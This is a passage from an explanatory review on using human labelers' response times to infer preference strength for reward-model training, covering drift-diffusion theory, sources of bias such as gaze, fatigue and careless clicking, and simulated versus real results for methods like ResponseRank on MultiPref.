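*Single-trial dynamics explain magnitude sensitive decision making* describes a possible reason for the effect. When both options are good and hard to tell apart, people may accept a small risk of picking the slightly worse one to finish sooner. If labelers do this, their fast answers will make some weak preferences look strong, and this bias could grow as a language model improves and produces more pairs of excellent answers.

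### Attention and gaze

Krajbich, Armel and Rangel also recorded where people looked during their snack experiment. They proposed a version of the drift-diffusion model in which evidence favours whichever food a person is looking at, so the drift depends on gaze as well as on the utility difference.

Suppose answer A is worth 3 to a labeler and answer B is worth 2, and the labeler gives the answer they aren't looking at only 30% of its normal weight. While they look at A, the drift is 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 in A's favour. While they look at B, it is 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 in B's favour. If they switch often enough for the average drift to decide the outcome, a boundary of 1 gives these results:

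| Share of time looking at A | Average drift towards A | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.05 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 70% | 1.35 | 0.65 |

The utility difference is 1 in every row. Random variation in gaze adds noise to the inference. But if a bold heading or a large table draws the eye to one answer, it biases the inference, because the labeler may choose that answer both faster and more often. Adding response times to the choices would then make the error worse, since the fast choices would look like a strong preference for that answer. Randomizing which answer appears on the left removes the effect of position but not the effect of formatting, which stays with the answer.

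People may also overlook part of what an option is worth. In the studies of delayed rewards, each option had an immediate reward and a later one, and people gave the later one too little weight. In the first study, people chose faster when the immediate rewards differed more, but a larger difference in the delayed rewards had no detectable effect on speed. Response times seem to reflect the differences people take into account, which may leave out things they would care about if they noticed them. If a labeler misses a dangerous sentence, it can't affect their choice or their response time.

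### Practice, fatigue and careless clicking

People usually speed up with practice, as they did in the experiment with lines. The participants in *Dissociable roles of cortical excitation-inhibition balance* also answered faster as the trials went on. If the order of pairs is random, practice only adds noise. But many projects group their tasks by topic. A labeler who did the coding questions in the first week and the poems in the second would seem to have stronger preferences about poems. Comparing answers only within the same labeler doesn't remove this bias, because the labeler's own speed changed between the two topics.

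In *Sensitivity of reaction time to the magnitude of rewards*, reaction times also fell from one block of trials to the next. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting each block's average time across all participants. This removes the speed-up that people share, but not the extra speed-up of someone who learns unusually fast. Fatigue is harder to correct this way, because one tired labeler may slow down while another starts clicking at random.

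Careless clicking is a serious problem for any method that gives fast answers more weight. Suppose a labeler clicks at random on 10 of 100 pairs, and these are their 10 fastest answers. If a developer treats the labeler's 20 fastest answers as strong preferences, half of them will be random clicks. Ranking each labeler's times separately doesn't help, because the random clicks are still that labeler's fastest answers.

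In an online survey for *The link between response time and preference, variance and processing heterogeneity*, Campbell, Mørkbak and Olsen (2018) asked 592 Danes from a standing panel to make 12 choices between kinds of honey that differed in price, origin and production. The fastest fifth spent about 13 seconds per choice and the slowest fifth about 47 seconds.

The researchers worried that panel members who took part for the reward would answer too quickly to express real preferences. Some of their models classified 25 to 30% of people as choosing almost at random. But these models treated everyone else as having the same tastes, so some of the people classified this way may have had unusual tastes rather than answered carelessly. More than a quarter of people also seemed to ignore the third option in each choice, an ordinary imported honey.

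Campbell and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that slower people chose less consistently on average and that the fastest group was the most likely to have considered every option. This could be because people with weak preferences are slow and inconsistent or, more simply, because some of the slow people were doing something else at the same time. The survey recorded only click times, so the researchers couldn't tell careful thought from distraction.

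A minimum time, like the one proposed for the toy experiment with texts, won't exclude a labeler who looks away for a minute and then guesses. It may also remove honest answers from people who noticed something absurd in the first line. In an earlier survey of anglers, Campbell and colleagues tried to find cut-off times for fast and slow respondents, and concluded that they couldn't justify excluding anyone based on time.

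### Hurrying when others watch

People may also change their speed on purpose. Konovalov and Krajbich tested this with a bargaining game. They assigned each buyer a private value for a voucher, between 0 and 100 units. A seller named a price, and the buyer accepted or rejected it. If the buyer rejected it, the seller made a second and final offer, but any deal at that stage was worth 20% less to both sides.

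A buyer who valued the voucher at 60 took longer on average to reject a price of 40 than one who valued it at 50, because the first buyer was giving up a larger profit. A slow rejection was therefore a sign that the buyer might pay more. When sellers saw these times in writing, they asked slow buyers for higher prices in a later task based on the same rejections.

In another version of the game, 90 people played one half of the session with the buyer's speed visible to the seller and the other half with it hidden. In the second half, buyers answered faster when sellers could see their speed. After a rejection, sellers who could see the speed earned an average of 13.7 units, against 10.7 for those who couldn't. In the first half, neither buyers nor sellers showed much sign of using speed, so they may have needed experience to realise that it mattered.

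Buyers' response times reflected how much they stood to gain even when they knew the seller was watching. The experimenters had set the buyers' values, so this is independent evidence for the association claim. *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* reports the same pattern on eBay, where buyers and sellers take hours longer to accept bad offers and to reject good ones.

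Labelers have no opponent to bargain with, but they could still hurry to make an opinion count for more, or slow down to look diligent. Konovalov and Krajbich note that hurrying leads to more mistakes, while waiting usually has no downside. A labeler paid by the hour would earn more by waiting. If labelers changed their speed equally on every pair, the order of their response times would stay the same, but if they hurried only on certain topics, their preferences on those topics would seem stronger than they are.

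### Rules and conflicts

Some choices need no weighing. In the bargaining game, a buyer should reject any price above the voucher's value, and doesn't need to work out how far above it is. Konovalov and Krajbich found that buyers were faster on these offers than the value and the price alone would predict. In *Dissociable roles of cortical excitation-inhibition balance*, people were also faster on trials the researchers called no-brainers, even after allowing for the difference in value.

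A labeler might follow a simple rule, such as choosing any answer that cites a source over one that doesn't. Their response time then depends on how quickly they spot the citation, and is little evidence of how much they value it. The rule may come from the project's instructions rather than the labeler's own preferences. Inferring preference strength from response time is therefore biased towards features that are easy to spot, because labelers answer quickly when a rule applies, however small the utility difference is.

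Conflicting information slows people down. *Rethinking fast and slow* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues, 2016), a reply to Krajbich and colleagues, discusses an experiment by De Neys and Glumicic. In this kind of problem, people might read that 99.5% of a group are nurses and that Paul, a member of the group, is described as seeming more like a doctor, then judge which he is. Most people follow the description, but they took about five seconds longer to do so when the numbers contradicted it than when the two agreed. People took longer on conflicting problems whichever answer they gave.

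Pennycook and colleagues accept that the drift-diffusion model can explain this delay, since contradictory evidence would reduce the drift. They think another result is harder to explain with the model. When the numbers were less lopsided, such as 700 to 300 instead of 995 to 5, people who followed the description were delayed less, but people who followed the numbers took as long as before. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that this second group spent most of their time overcoming the stereotype, which was equally strong in both versions.

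These are judgements about facts, and preferences may work differently. But suppose answer A is better than answer B by 5 for accuracy and worse by 3 for tone, a utility difference of 2. In another pair, A is better by 2 for accuracy and the tone is the same. The two preferences are equally strong, but if weighing accuracy against tone takes extra time, the first will look weaker when judged by response time. A developer would then give too little weight to the choices labelers had considered most carefully.

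Kaufmann and colleagues warn that slow answers can come from people deliberating over valued but conflicting options, and they cite the honey survey. That survey measured how consistently people chose and which options they considered, but it didn't vary how much the options conflicted, so the reasoning problems are better evidence for this point.

### Comparing a labeler's answers with each other

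Kaufmann and colleagues accept that raw response times are a poor measure of preference strength, so they stratify the data, comparing times only within groups such as one labeler's answers to the same kind of text. Within a group, differences in caution and reading speed should mostly cancel out. Because only the order of the times counts, a labeler who takes a ten-minute break has no more effect than one who takes slightly too long.

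Konovalov and Krajbich cite a result by Gill and Prowse from a game where players try to anticipate each other's guesses. People who took longer on average earned more, but each person earned less on their own slower decisions. Careful people are slow and do well, while each person is slowest on the decisions they find hardest. A researcher who pooled everyone's decisions could easily have found the wrong relation between time and earnings, or none.

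Stratification works less well for causes that vary from one pair to the next:

| Cause | Comparing answers by one labeler | Comparing texts of similar length | Changing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | Works if their caution stays the same | No effect | Identical instructions reduce the differences |
| Reading and complexity | Removes differences in reading speed | Removes most of the effect of length, but not of complexity | Letting people read before the clock starts helps, but some will already have decided |
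| Two good answers | No effect | No effect | Compare pairs of similar overall quality |
| Gaze | No effect | No effect | Random positions and plain formatting |
| Practice and fatigue | Works only for answers given close together | No effect | Random order and shorter sessions |
| Careless clicking | No effect | Exposes impossibly fast answers | Repeat some pairs to check consistency |
| Changing speed on purpose | Works if they change it equally on every pair | No effect | Don't reward or penalise speed |
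| Rules | No effect | No effect | Ask for the reason behind the choice |
| Conflict | No effect | No effect | Ask about accuracy, tone and so on separately |

Response time can be evidence of preference strength even if some other causes of fast or slow answers haven't been removed. Preference strength has to affect the remaining differences in response time enough that faster answers reflect stronger preferences more often than not. The laboratory studies suggest this is realistic for short, similar choices, though not necessarily for long and varied texts.

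Comparing answers only within a group also discards information. Ranking each labeler's times separately hides the difference between one who cares deeply about every medical question and one who hardly cares at all. Every group has a fastest answer, even if the labeler was nearly indifferent throughout. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* raises a similar problem with experiments that compare conditions, where the faster responses may still be slow enough to be deliberate.

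Developers can make the comparisons within each group more alike by dividing the data more finely, but this leaves fewer comparisons in each group to rank against each other. When Kaufmann and colleagues grouped a set of labels by labeler alone, 2% of the comparisons had no other comparison in their group. When they also divided the texts into 8 length bands, the share rose to 14%, and with 32 bands it reached 42%. A comparison that is alone in its group can't be ranked by response time, so the method learns only from the choice.

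## Simulated response times and how they differ from human ones

Because nobody knows real labelers' utilities, researchers test most of these methods on simulated response times. They assign a utility to every option, then use a formula to generate a choice and a response time from the difference in utility between the two options in each pair. They can then compare the trained reward model with the utilities they assigned.

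Simulated response times come from formulas in which stronger preferences produce faster answers, so a simulation can't test whether people behave this way. It can only show what a training method would gain if they did, and that result depends on how closely the simulated times resemble human ones.

### Times from models fitted to real people

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* simulates a system that has to find a person's favourite option within a fixed amount of that person's time. This is called a bandit problem, after the slot machine, because the system must keep deciding what to try next.

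The system describes each option by a list of features and assumes utility is a weighted sum of them. It asks questions that help separate the remaining options, estimates the person's weights from the answers, and drops the options with the lowest estimated utilities. It repeats this until one option is left.

To estimate the weights, the system codes each choice as +1 or −1 and divides the average choice on each question by the average decision time. This is the ratio derived earlier from the drift-diffusion model. If someone picks A (coded +1) nine times out of ten and takes 0.8 seconds on average, the average choice is 0.8 and the ratio is 1. If they pick A every time and take 0.4 seconds, the ratio is 2.5. The system then uses ordinary linear regression to find the weights that best match these ratios.

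The researchers compared this method with logistic regression on the choices alone. They also tried a choice-only version that concentrates on close questions, where choices reveal the most. People answer close questions slowly, so that version can ask fewer questions in the time available.

The simulations began with three datasets of human choices and response times. In one, 42 people answered between 60 and 200 questions about food gambles, each offering an even chance of getting one of two foods. In another, 31 people compared each of 17 snacks with a reference snack ten times. The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person's data, then generated new choices and times from it. The bandit system received these simulated times instead of the recorded ones.

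On all three datasets, the system picked the wrong favourite less often when it used times as well as choices. It did about as well with total response times as with decision times, so not knowing the non-decision time seemed to matter little. But this was an easy test, because each simulated person had the same non-decision time on every question, averaging 0.75 seconds for the food gambles and 0.37 seconds for the snacks. Reading times that varied by a minute between pairs of texts could reduce accuracy much more.

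The fitted models preserve some real differences between people. In the food gambles, the boundary ranged from 0.72 to 2.47, so when choosing between two equally good options, the hastiest person would take 0.5 seconds on average and the most cautious 6.1. But the simulated times leave out any behaviour the model can't express, such as getting faster with practice. The simulated people would have followed the model exactly even if it had fitted the recordings badly.

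### The same gambles with recorded times

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) used the recorded times from the same 42 people. It trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to infer a new person's preferences from a few of that person's answers without being retrained.

They prove that a simplified transformer can't do this correctly for every new person from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. It can if it also receives response times that follow the drift-diffusion model, because the same ratio then reveals the utility difference.

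Sun and colleagues tested the idea with GPT-2, an early language model, on both simulated and recorded response times. The table shows how often the model predicted a choice correctly. For the recorded times, the model already had 16 answers from the new person or group.

| | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated times, preferences like those in training | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated times, unfamiliar preferences | 69.4% | 87.5% |
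| Recorded times, preferences like those in training | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Recorded times, unfamiliar preferences | 63.1% | 70.5% |

For unfamiliar preferences, adding response times raised accuracy by 18 percentage points in the simulation and 7 with recordings of human responses. With only four example answers, the gain on the recordings was 2 points. The two tests used different options and preferences, so the difference in gains doesn't come only from the response times. The simulation also helped the method by averaging the times of several simulated people with identical preferences.

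The gain on the recordings is better evidence than any simulated result, but the two versions also had different training goals, so the response times may not account for all of it. The people in this experiment were choosing food for themselves, which is very different from judging two answers written by a language model.

### A training formula that corrects its own errors

Sawarni and colleagues also start from the ratio of average choice to average time, but they want to use it on datasets with one answer per pair. No average exists for a single answer, so they train one model to predict the mean decision time, *t*, from the content of the pair. A simple way to train the reward model is then to minimise

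(Y − r·t)²

where *Y* is +1 or −1 depending on the choice and *r* is the estimated reward difference. Any error in *t* passes straight into *r*. If the predicted time is a quarter too long, the estimated reward difference is a fifth too small.

Their alternative, which they call an orthogonal loss, adds a correction:

(Y − (T − t)·q − r·t)²

Here *T* is the recorded decision time and *q* is a rough first estimate of the reward difference, for instance from ordinary training on the choices. If the recorded times are usually shorter than predicted, the correction raises the estimated strength. Over many answers, the error that remains in *r* is

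(true mean time − t) × (true reward difference − q) / t

The orthogonal formula's error is the product of two errors, one in the predicted decision time and one in the rough estimate of the reward difference, so it is small if either estimate is nearly right. Suppose the true reward difference is 2, which gives a mean decision time of 0.48 when the boundary is 1. If the predicted time is 0.6 and the rough estimate of the reward difference is 1.5, the simple formula gives 1.61 and the orthogonal one gives 1.90.

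Sawarni and colleagues tested the orthogonal loss on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 computer-generated images and their prompts. The dataset also records which images people preferred, but the researchers simulated both the preferences and the response times. They scored each image with PickScore, a model that rates how well an image suits its prompt. They then used the difference between two images' scores as the drift of a diffusion process, which generated a choice and a response time. The orthogonal loss recovered the PickScore differences more accurately than the simple formula or training on choices alone.

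In another simulation, which shows where the benefit comes from, the researchers used random neural networks as the true reward functions, drew 2,000 pairs, and varied the boundary. They measured the squared error of the estimated rewards and the regret, which is the utility lost by always picking the option the trained model scores higher.

| | Error, boundary 0.5 | Error, boundary 2.5 | Regret, boundary 0.5 | Regret, boundary 2.5 |
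|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 13.1 | 20.2 | 0.298 | 0.376 |
| Simple formula with times | 10.3 | 13.2 | 0.254 | 0.317 |
| Orthogonal loss with times | 9.3 | 10.1 | 0.254 | 0.309 |

The orthogonal loss clearly improves the estimates of preference strength, particularly at the higher boundary, where choices are more consistent and so less informative. But almost all of the reduction in regret comes from using response times at all, and the orthogonal loss adds little when the trained model only has to pick the better of two options.

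Sawarni and colleagues also claim that their loss is robust to errors in non-decision time. According to a corollary in their paper, a small error affects the reward estimate only at second order, so halving the error would cut its effect by at least three quarters.

A simple case casts doubt on this claim. Suppose a developer subtracts too little reading time, so that every recorded decision time is too long by *d*. The model that predicts mean times learns from the same records, so its predictions are too long by *d* as well. The two errors cancel in T − t, which leaves the correction nothing to correct. The loss then multiplies the true reward difference by

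true mean time / (true mean time + d)

With *d* at 0.1 and a boundary of 1, a reward difference of 0.5 is estimated as 0.45, and a difference of 4 as 2.86. For small errors, the distortion is roughly proportional to *d*. It is worst for strong preferences, which response times should be most helpful in measuring. The estimates keep the preferences in the correct order here only because *d* is the same for every pair.

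### Ranking comparisons by speed

ResponseRank, the method that Kaufmann and colleagues propose, uses only the order of the times. It works as follows:

1. Stratify the comparisons, for instance into one group per labeler.
2. Use the click to label the two options in each comparison as winner and loser.
3. Sort the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest.
4. Add an imaginary comparison with a strength of exactly zero, called the anchor, at the bottom of each list.
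5. Train the reward model to make these rankings as probable as possible, taking the strength of each comparison to be the winner's score minus the loser's.

The method may also split a group into several shorter rankings, either to separate answers with identical times or to fit each ranking in memory during training.

The Plackett–Luce model gives the probability of a ranking by filling the list from the top. At each place, the chance that a comparison comes next is the exponential of its strength divided by the sum of the exponentials of the strengths of all items not yet placed, including the anchor.

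Suppose a labeler answers three pairs in 2, 8 and 20 seconds, and the reward model gives the winners leads of 2, 1 and 0.5. The probability of the observed ranking is 0.58 × 0.51 × 0.62 = 0.18, and the penalty is its negative logarithm, 1.70. If the leads were 0.5, 1 and 2 instead, the reward model would still score every chosen answer higher, but the penalty would be 3.58. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training would penalize both cases equally.

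The anchor keeps the direction of each choice in the formula. A comparison should rank above zero, so the penalty rises if the reward model scores the loser higher than the winner. When a group has only one comparison, the formula becomes exactly the Bradley–Terry model, so a developer can mix answers that have response times with answers that don't.

### ResponseRank on three kinds of simulated times

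Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on artificial items, each consisting of 20 random numbers. They used a random neural network to assign each item a utility. They trained the reward model on 50 comparisons, tested it on 200 new ones, and repeated this 100 times with fresh data.

The simulated times come from three settings. In the deterministic setting, the better item is always chosen and the time is 10/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the size of the utility difference. In the log-normal setting, choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and times vary randomly around the same curve with a long tail of slow answers, which human times often have too. In the diffusion setting, a simulated evidence path produces both the choice and the time. In each of the two noisy settings, log-normal and diffusion, about 8% of choices went to the worse item.

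The researchers then randomly assigned the comparisons to five groups and multiplied all the response times in each group by that group's own random number, to simulate five labelers who work at very different speeds. To measure how well the reward model had learned preference strength, they calculated the correlation between the true and estimated sizes of the utility differences. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the model learned nothing about strength. They measured accuracy as the share of new choices the model predicted correctly.

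| | Diffusion: correlation | Diffusion: accuracy | Log-normal: correlation | Log-normal: accuracy | Deterministic: correlation | Deterministic: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, choices only | 0.50 | 76.3% | 0.53 | 76.9% | 0.53 | 77.7% |
| ResponseRank | 0.56 | 77.7% | 0.68 | 80.8% | 0.67 | 82.1% |
| ResponseRank without groups | 0.33 | 69.9% | 0.38 | 71.0% | 0.42 | 73.3% |
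| ResponseRank with shuffled times | 0.23 | 67.2% | 0.26 | 67.3% | 0.27 | 69.0% |

ResponseRank did best in all three settings, but its advantage was much smaller with diffusion times, which have the most support from psychology. That advantage was 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, about two standard errors if the two methods' runs are independent. The order of diffusion times tracks preference strength less reliably than the order of log-normal times does.

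ResponseRank loses its advantage when the times are shuffled, so the advantage comes from the information in the times and not merely from the ranking formula. Kaufmann and colleagues also see a sign of robustness, because the method still predicts choices better than chance with shuffled times. But a developer can always ignore the times and use Bradley–Terry training, which was about nine points more accurate than ResponseRank with shuffled times. That loss is larger than the gain from informative times, which was at most 4.4 points.

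A likely reason is that each ranking contains more claims about how strong the preferences are than about which item is better. For a group of about ten comparisons, a ranking contains about ten claims about which item is better, and about 45 about which of two preferences is stronger. If the response times are meaningless, the 45 claims are noise and can outweigh the ten that come from the clicks.

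Using response times without the groups also worked worse than ignoring the times. The paper's text describes the ungrouped version as slightly better than the baseline, but in the results tables it scores four to six points below Bradley–Terry training, which doesn't use the times. The grouped version had an advantage that real developers lack, because the researchers knew exactly which answers shared a speed. Differences in speed were also the only distortion in the simulated times, so grouping removed the whole problem, which it wouldn't do with real labelers.

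### Where simulated and human times part ways

The simulations don't all make the same simplifications, but each of these is common.

| In many simulations | In human data |
|---|---|
| Non-decision time is constant | Estimates for the people choosing food gambles ranged from 0.2 to 1.9 seconds, and reading time also varies with the text |
| Everyone has the same boundary | Estimates for the same people ranged from 0.72 to 2.47 |
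| The drift and starting point are the same whenever a pair appears | People's errors are sometimes unusually fast and sometimes unusually slow, which suggests that both vary |
| Right and wrong choices of the same pair are equally fast | Palmer and colleagues' observers were slower when they were wrong, as were most of Milosavljevic and colleagues' students without time pressure |
| Each answer is independent of earlier ones | Duffy and Smith's participants became faster with practice |
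| Everyone pays attention | Some people in Campbell and colleagues' survey may have chosen almost at random |

Kaufmann and colleagues' diffusion simulator can vary the drift, the starting point and the non-decision time, but they set all three kinds of variation to zero. The earlier formulas show what variation in the drift and the starting point would change. In each row below, the boundary is 1 and the drift averages 1.

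| | Mean time when right | Mean time when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drift always 1, evidence starts at zero | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Drift always 1, evidence starts at +0.5 or −0.5 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Drift 0 or 2, evidence starts at zero | 0.66 | 0.98 |

Errors are fast when the starting point varies, because most of them happen because the labeler was already leaning towards the wrong answer. If the drift varies instead, most errors happen when it is zero, which is also when responses are slowest.

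Variation in the drift also biases the estimates. In the last row, the average choice divided by the average time is 0.65, but the average drift is 1. Choices alone give 0.53, so using response times reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

A developer with many answers to the same pair could look for such problems. Echenique and colleagues point out that choice and response time are independent in a diffusion model with constant boundaries and a constant drift. A labeler who chooses A 88% of the time should therefore choose it at the same rate in fast and slow answers. If the boundary shrank from 1 to 0.5 over time, the share would fall from 88% to 73% as answers got slower. A varying drift could also make the share fall, so this check can reject the simplest model without showing what is wrong with it. Echenique and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Fudenberg, Newey, Strack and Strzalecki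 for formal tests of the model.

### How small departures can mislead a method

In their 2026 paper, Echenique and colleagues do let the drift vary. Each simulated answer comes from a new labeler with their own preferences, which has the same mathematical effect as one labeler whose drift changes. They give each answer a value based on the choice and the response time, and prove that the average of these values equals the average drift, whatever the mix of preferences. In their simulations, their method's error keeps shrinking as answers are added, while the error of the choice-only method levels off.

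Calculating these values requires knowing the boundary, which is assumed to be the same for everyone. It is estimated from how rare very short times are, since evidence seldom reaches a distant boundary quickly. This works well on simulated data, where the true boundary was 1.25, but the estimate depends very heavily on the fastest answers.

Suppose 1% of 5,000 answers are careless clicks after 0.05 units of time (half a second if one unit is ten seconds). The formula from Echenique and colleagues would then give a boundary of about 0.54. With no careless clicks but 0.1 units of non-decision time in every answer, it would give about 2.3. They discuss an adjustment for non-decision time in an appendix, and acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators or over time. Their earlier success with recorded choices between delayed payments doesn't rule out such errors, because that test was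 unaffected by any error that scaled all the preferences up or down.

Careless clicks would also affect ResponseRank in a way its simulations don't show. In the simulated data, wrong choices happen mostly when two items are nearly equal. These answers tend to be slow, so they rank near the bottom, where they do less harm. A careless click is fast, so it goes to the top of the ranking, where a wrong choice does more harm.

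If the labeler clicks the wrong option in the weakest pair of the earlier example, where the leads were 2, 1 and 0.5, training pushes that pair's scores in the wrong direction. With ResponseRank, the push, measured by the slope of the penalty, is 0.43 if the wrong answer was the slowest of the three and 0.95 if it was the fastest. With Bradley–Terry training, it would be 0.62 in both cases. ResponseRank therefore reduces the effect of slow errors, which its simulations include, but increases the effect of fast errors, which they leave out.

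Researchers could make simulated labelers more realistic by borrowing from models of human behaviour. In Bian and colleagues' model, for example, people can lapse into guessing for several answers in a row. A simulated labeler that did the same would produce a run of fast, random clicks, which would test the assumptions that attention is constant and that answers are independent.

### What success in a simulation means

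Kaufmann and colleagues also included a method that shows how much a simulated result can depend on the formula behind it. It estimates preference strength directly from response time, using the same curve, 10/(1 + d), that generated the deterministic and log-normal times. The table gives the correlation between true and estimated strengths.

| | Bradley–Terry | Method that assumes the curve | ResponseRank |
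|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal times, equal speeds | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Diffusion times, equal speeds | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Log-normal times, different speeds | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Diffusion times, different speeds | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.56 |

The method that assumes a specific response-time curve does best when the simulated times follow that curve and all labelers work at the same speed. A researcher who ran only that simulation would recommend it. But it does no better than ignoring response times when they come from a diffusion model, and much worse when labelers differ in speed.

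ResponseRank does well in every row because it doesn't depend on the exact shape of the curve. It does assume that stronger preferences get faster answers within each group, and all of these simulations satisfy that assumption, apart from random noise. They therefore show that the method can handle different curves, but not that real labelers' response times follow any such curve. Kaufmann and colleagues describe their synthetic data as "far from perfectly realistic".

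The same limit applies to the bandit simulations and the Pick-a-Pic experiment. In each, the researchers built in a relation between preference strength and response speed, and their method recovered it. This check is worthwhile, since a method that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to work with people, but it provides no evidence that labellers answer faster when their preferences are stronger.

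Simulations would be more informative if researchers also used them to find when a method stops working. They could gradually add careless clicks, make long texts more common in one topic than another, or have labelers give up quickly on difficult pairs, as in Gonçalves's model. At some point, using the response times would give worse results than ignoring them. Researchers can only tell whether a dataset has passed that point by using times recorded from real labelers.

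## Response times of people who label language-model answers

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested ResponseRank on response times from real labelers. They used MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 people compared answers from language models. Two crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in a relevant subject judged each of its 10,461 pairs.

In MultiPref, labelers chose the better answer or declared a tie, and marked their preference as slight or clear. They also compared the answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and justified their choices. MultiPref records one total time for all this.

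### Ranking the pairs by time

The researchers grouped the data by labeler and by eight bands of text length, so they compared times only between one person's answers about texts of similar length. They ranked the comparisons in pairs, with the faster one higher, because longer rankings do more harm when the times are noisy.

To imitate an ordinary dataset, they trained on one randomly chosen label per pair and ignored ties, which made up 26% of the labels. They left out pairs with very long answers and kept 2,000 of the remaining 9,846 for testing. They repeated the procedure 30 times, with a new random split each time.

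They also trained models on data ordered by stated strength, by agreement and at random. The agreement score counts a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5. If three labelers clearly prefer A and one slightly prefers B, the score is (3 − 0.5)/4, or about 0.63.

The main test was RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models. On most of its questions, the model must pick the best of four answers, so random guessing would score about 25%. The table also gives scores on the original RewardBench.

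| How the comparisons were ranked | RewardBench 2 | Original RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| By agreement among the four labelers | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| By stated strength | 53.2% | 79.2% |
| Not ranked (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% | 78.4% |
| In random order | 47.7% | 76.3% |
| By time | 47.2% | 74.0% |

On RewardBench 2, ranking by time did no better than ranking at random; the difference of 0.5 points is well within its standard error of about 1.3. Both scored about five points lower than training that ignored the times. Bradley–Terry training scored 46.2% with half of the training data and 48.6% with 60% of it, so ranking by time lowered the score about as much as discarding nearly half of the comparisons.

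On MultiPref's own test pairs, ranking by time predicted 72.4% of the majority's choices, random ranking 72.2% and Bradley–Terry training 70.9%. The small difference between the two rankings suggests that the times contributed little to the gain over Bradley–Terry training. Kaufmann and colleagues think that the ranking formula makes the model less likely to overfit, meaning to learn quirks of the training data that don't carry over to new pairs. Bradley–Terry training did better than either ranking, at 74.2%, when they stopped it after two passes through the data instead of three.

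Across the 30 runs, the advantage of ranking by response time over random order on the MultiPref test pairs was 0.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.35, so the times probably added less than one point. Changing or removing the length bands had very little effect on the results. When the researchers also stopped separating the labelers, ranking by time did worse than random order on these pairs. They suggest that some labelers who were always fast may have given poor labels, which the method treated as strong preferences.

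### How closely the times followed agreement

Kaufmann and colleagues also looked directly for a relation between response time and preference strength. They used agreement among the four labelers as a substitute for preference strength, because the true strengths are unknown. If fast answers signal strong preferences, response time should correlate negatively with agreement.

| Correlation between | Among | Value |
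|---|---|---|
| Time and text length | One labeler's answers | +0.47 |
| Text length and agreement | One labeler's answers | −0.07 |
| Time and agreement | All answers | −0.05 |
| Time and agreement | One labeler's answers | −0.08 |
| Time and agreement | One labeler's answers to texts of similar length | −0.05 |

The within-labeler values are medians across labelers. People took longer over longer texts (correlation +0.47), so the log isn't meaningless, but length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in a labeler's times.

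The correlation between response time and agreement is negative, as expected, but tiny (−0.05). With nearly 10,000 pairs, it is probably not due to chance. Comparing each labeler's answers only with that labeler's other answers strengthens it to −0.08, as one would expect if differences in personal speed had hidden part of the relation.

Controlling for length weakens the correlation again, to the −0.05 that Kaufmann and colleagues found, because labelers took longer over longer texts and also agreed slightly less about them. If length had only added noise to the response times, removing its effect would have strengthened the correlation to about −0.09. The standard formula for removing the effect of a third variable also gives −0.05 from the other numbers in the table. Over a third of the relation within labelers therefore came from length, which a developer can measure without recording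 response times.

Other researchers have found the same link between length and disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested six features of texts, including length, rare words, hedging and negation. Only length had a statistically significant relation to disagreement among human coders.

A correlation of −0.05 also explains why the training failed. If both measures were roughly normally distributed, the faster of two comparisons would have the higher agreement about 52% of the time. Ranking comparisons by time was therefore little better than ranking them at random, at least if agreement is a good guide to strength.

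### Why the relation might be so weak

The simplest explanation is that labelers don't answer faster when their preferences are stronger. They might give up quickly on hard pairs, as in Gonçalves's model, or spend most of their time on reading they would do however strong their preference.

Kaufmann and colleagues suspect the labelling form instead. Suppose a labeller needs 10 seconds to decide on one pair and 30 on another, then spends between one and four minutes on the ratings and the justification. The 20-second difference would be hard to detect in the total time. The extra work could also bias the times, because a labeller with a strong preference may have more reasons to give and so take longer over the pairs they decided fastest. The researchers couldn't test this explanation because MultiPref doesn't record when the labeller made the choice.

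Agreement between labelers may also be a poor measure of how strongly one person feels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In about 39% of MultiPref's pairs, labelers disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a clear preference. In 11% of the pairs, each answer had a labeler who clearly preferred it.

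These disagreements were mostly matters of taste. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of them by hand and found that differences in length or detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases. In one example, the question was whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers had 356 and 53 words. A labeler who likes short answers and one who likes thorough ones could both decide at once and feel strongly about their choices. Because they answered quickly but disagreed, the pair would count as evidence against a link between fast answers and strong preferences, even though both labelers fit that pattern.

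The good result for ranking by agreement doesn't settle this question, because the method used all four labels for each pair and so could identify the answers almost everyone prefers. That helps with predicting a majority's choice or passing a benchmark, even if it reveals little about how strongly one labeler prefers an answer.

A labeler's own statement of preference strength is closer to what the theory describes, but it has problems too. Ranking by stated strength beat Bradley–Terry training by only 0.6 points on RewardBench 2, which could be chance. A third of the comparisons had no partner with a different stated strength, so the method learned only from the labeler's choice in those cases. The statements can also be unstable. After the repeat test described earlier, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on the "much better" judgements.

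Ignoring ties may also have hidden part of the relation, because the 26% of labels left out of training probably included many of the weakest preferences.

### How noise can shrink a correlation

Noise in two measurements makes the correlation between them look weaker than the true one, an effect called attenuation. Its size depends on the reliability of each measurement, which is the share of its variation that comes from the thing it is meant to measure. If the errors are random and unrelated to each other,

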